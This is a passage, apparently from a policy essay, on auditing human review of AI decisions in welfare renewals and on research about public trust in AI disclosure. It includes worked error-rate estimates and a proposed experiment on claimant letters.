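> An AI tool marked your renewal form incomplete. An officer checked this against the documents listed below. Officers sometimes miss the tool's mistakes. If you have already sent what we are asking for, or if a document is missing from the list, you can call this number and a different officer will review your form. Your payments will continue during the review.

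An outsider can use the record to estimate how many people were affected by uncorrected errors. If 15% of the 3,000 "incomplete" marks were wrong, officers who catch 70% of errors would have corrected 315 of the 450 mistakes. The other 135 people would have received a letter asking for evidence they had already sent. The agency should publish that estimate itself, because most readers won't do the arithmetic.

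Readers can also check the figures against one another. Officers who correct 315 wrong marks and wrongly change 1.75% of the 2,550 right ones would make about 360 changes, which is the number in the record. Real figures would never match this closely, but a large gap would be worth asking about.

### How a reader could detect a breach

If the next quarter's record again lists 3,500 reviews but only 175 hours, reviewers spent an average of three minutes on each form, and the agency has broken its promise of 12 minutes. An average above 12 minutes would not prove that the agency kept its promise, because a few long reviews can raise the average even when many were rushed.

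Suppose instead that officers still spend the promised hours on review but change only 60 of 3,000 "incomplete" marks, while the specialists still find 15% of them wrong. The officers then caught at most 60 of about 450 errors, or 13%. Even at the bottom of the likely range for the true error rate, they would have caught no more than a fifth. The agency has kept its promise about time, but its review now catches few of the errors.

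Anyone who follows benefit law can check the date. If the rules changed on 1 October and the agency is still using the tool with the July rules in November, it has broken its promise to switch the tool off.

The claimant has the most reason to check, and she needs no statistics to do it. If she has receipts for five uploaded documents and the letter lists four, she can show that the officer did not open everything.

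All of this relies on accurate records. Software may log a document as "opened" when an officer has only clicked on it, and a manager under pressure could record hours that nobody worked. An outside auditor should therefore compare a sample of the logs with what officers did, and repeat some of the specialists' checks.

### What people want from human review

The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports a 2025 survey in which 37% of people were confident that agencies would maintain human oversight of AI in critical areas and 36% were not. Only 34% were confident that agencies would be open about how they use AI.

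Agencies may hope that promising human review will win over doubters. Naomi Aoki tested public trust in AI in an online experiment in Japan, published in 2021. The paper's title, as given in the University of Tokyo's *Faculty news*, stresses that assuring people that "humans are still in the decision loop" is important for public trust. An agency can easily give this assurance whether its reviewers catch most errors or hardly any.

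A larger British experiment suggests that people care more about other things. In *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,143 people in December 2019. Each respondent compared five pairs of AI-assisted systems for issuing work visas and five for parking permits, and picked one system from each pair. The researchers randomly varied features such as accuracy, cost and the right to appeal to estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

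| Change in the system | Work visas | Parking permits, little official discretion | Parking permits, wide official discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials make 75% of the decision instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| Algorithm is 99% accurate instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| No appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| No information about how the algorithm works | −3 | −5 | −3 |

The numbers are percentage points. Of the three effects of human involvement in the table, only the one for visas was clearly distinguishable from zero. Horvath and colleagues also expected human involvement to make people more forgiving of inaccurate systems, but found little evidence that it did. An administrator processed the application in every version, though, so the experiment varied how much of the decision officials made but never removed them. Respondents also saw all the features side by side in a table, which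 claimants rarely do.

Studies in other settings have found broadly similar results. In a medical choice experiment described in Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI*, a clinician's presence made people 18.4% more likely to choose a visit, but the AI's performance mattered more. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites a study in which the chance to contest a decision made it seem fairer, while human oversight had no detectable effect.

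In *Balancing automation and discretion* (2026), 43 people used a kiosk to renew an ID card and apply for social housing. Depending on the group, AI decided alone, AI decided under human supervision, or a person decided with AI advice. The measured responses did not differ significantly between groups, but with about 14 people in each, the study could have detected only a very large difference. In interviews, participants said they wanted oversight to be meaningful rather than symbolic, with a conversation before the decision to explain their circumstances and another afterwards to help with an appeal.

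People who depend on benefits are harder to reassure. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain for *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (2025). Participants chose between waiting, for example, eight weeks for a human administrator and getting a faster AI decision with a higher risk of wrongful refusal. Claimants were less willing than others to accept the AI. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) reports that telling some participants they could appeal to a human administrator raised trust only slightly, and that many British participants preferred human caseworkers even if the AI was just as fast and accurate.

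The right to appeal may have mattered more to Horvath's respondents because they had to choose between two AI systems, whereas Dong's could choose a person instead. Dong and colleagues also found that people who don't claim benefits overestimate how willing claimants are to accept AI, even when they are paid to guess correctly. An agency that tests its notice on its own staff or a general panel could easily make the same mistake.

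### Trust and warranted trust

An agency can lose trust by disclosing that it used AI. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found that people trust someone less after learning that the person used AI. This happened whether disclosure was mandatory or voluntary, and changing how it was framed did not prevent it. The researchers' own account, *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025), describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. Trust fell most when someone else exposed the use of AI.

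These experiments mostly concern individuals at work, so the size of the loss may differ for a welfare office. But an agency that doesn't disclose its use of AI risks having a journalist, court or inspector discover it, as happened with West Midlands Police's use of Copilot.

A disclosure should sometimes lower trust, because trust is warranted when it matches how well the review works. Suppose two agencies each promise that a person checks every output, but reviewers catch 70% of errors at one and 5% at the other. If the promise raises trust in both equally, it misleads the second agency's claimants. A good disclosure would raise trust in the first agency and lower it in the second. *From AI labels to trust*, a study of labels on AI-generated videos, argues that transparency may appropriately reduce confidence and that disclosure policies should aim for more than higher trust.

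Researchers could test for warranted trust by showing people the records of a good reviewer and a bad one and asking which is better. None of the experiments above did this, so they can't show which kind of disclosure helps people judge an agency correctly. An agency that picks whichever wording produces the most trust will tend to pick the vaguest reassurance.

### Whether disclosure helps people find errors or appeal

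The nearest evidence comes from the news experiment. Prajod and colleagues gave participants tokens to spend on seeing articles' sources and told them the supply was limited. Participants checked the source of 31% of articles with no notice about AI, 42% with a one-line notice and 46% with a detailed notice. The detailed notice described the steps AI had performed, mentioned human review and gave an address for reporting errors.

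The detailed notice prompted the most checking, but people were also least willing to subscribe to the outlet after seeing it, even though it said that a human had reviewed the article. Half would have subscribed when there was no notice, compared with 44% after the one-line notice and 28% after the detailed one, though the overall fall narrowly missed statistical significance.

Some of the extra checking may have had nothing to do with the notices. Everyone read the articles without notices first, so the last article always had a notice, and eight people said they used a token because they had reached the last article. Interest in the topic was the most common reason for checking. A token revealed only the name of the original news organisation and its headline. That would rarely be enough to expose an error, and the researchers did not count how many errors people found or reported.

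Other research leaves the same gap. Yurrita (2023) observed in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* that most studies test explanations in isolation rather than in relation to people's right to contest a decision. *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, a systematic review that looked at credibility and trust, found only ten studies of AI disclosure in journalism, few of which isolated the effect of disclosure. Yorke acknowledges that nobody has tested whether the proposed assurance record works.

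Information alone may not be enough. In 21 interviews about contesting public AI, Yurrita and co-authors found that people who had rented out their homes wanted help understanding a decision, support in challenging it and clarity about who was responsible. A phone line staffed by someone with access to the case file would meet more of those needs than additional figures would.

The invented housing agency could test what its letters achieve by sending half of its claimants, chosen at random, the letter above with the list of documents, and the other half the same letter without the list. Each half would include roughly the same number of wrong letters, about 270 over a year, so the agency could compare how many requests for a fresh look succeeded without rechecking every file. If 54 succeeded without the list and 108 with it, the list would have doubled the share of wrong letters that claimants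 got corrected, from 20% to 40%. The agency should also count failed requests, because a letter that prompts thousands of needless calls would take officers away from reviewing forms.
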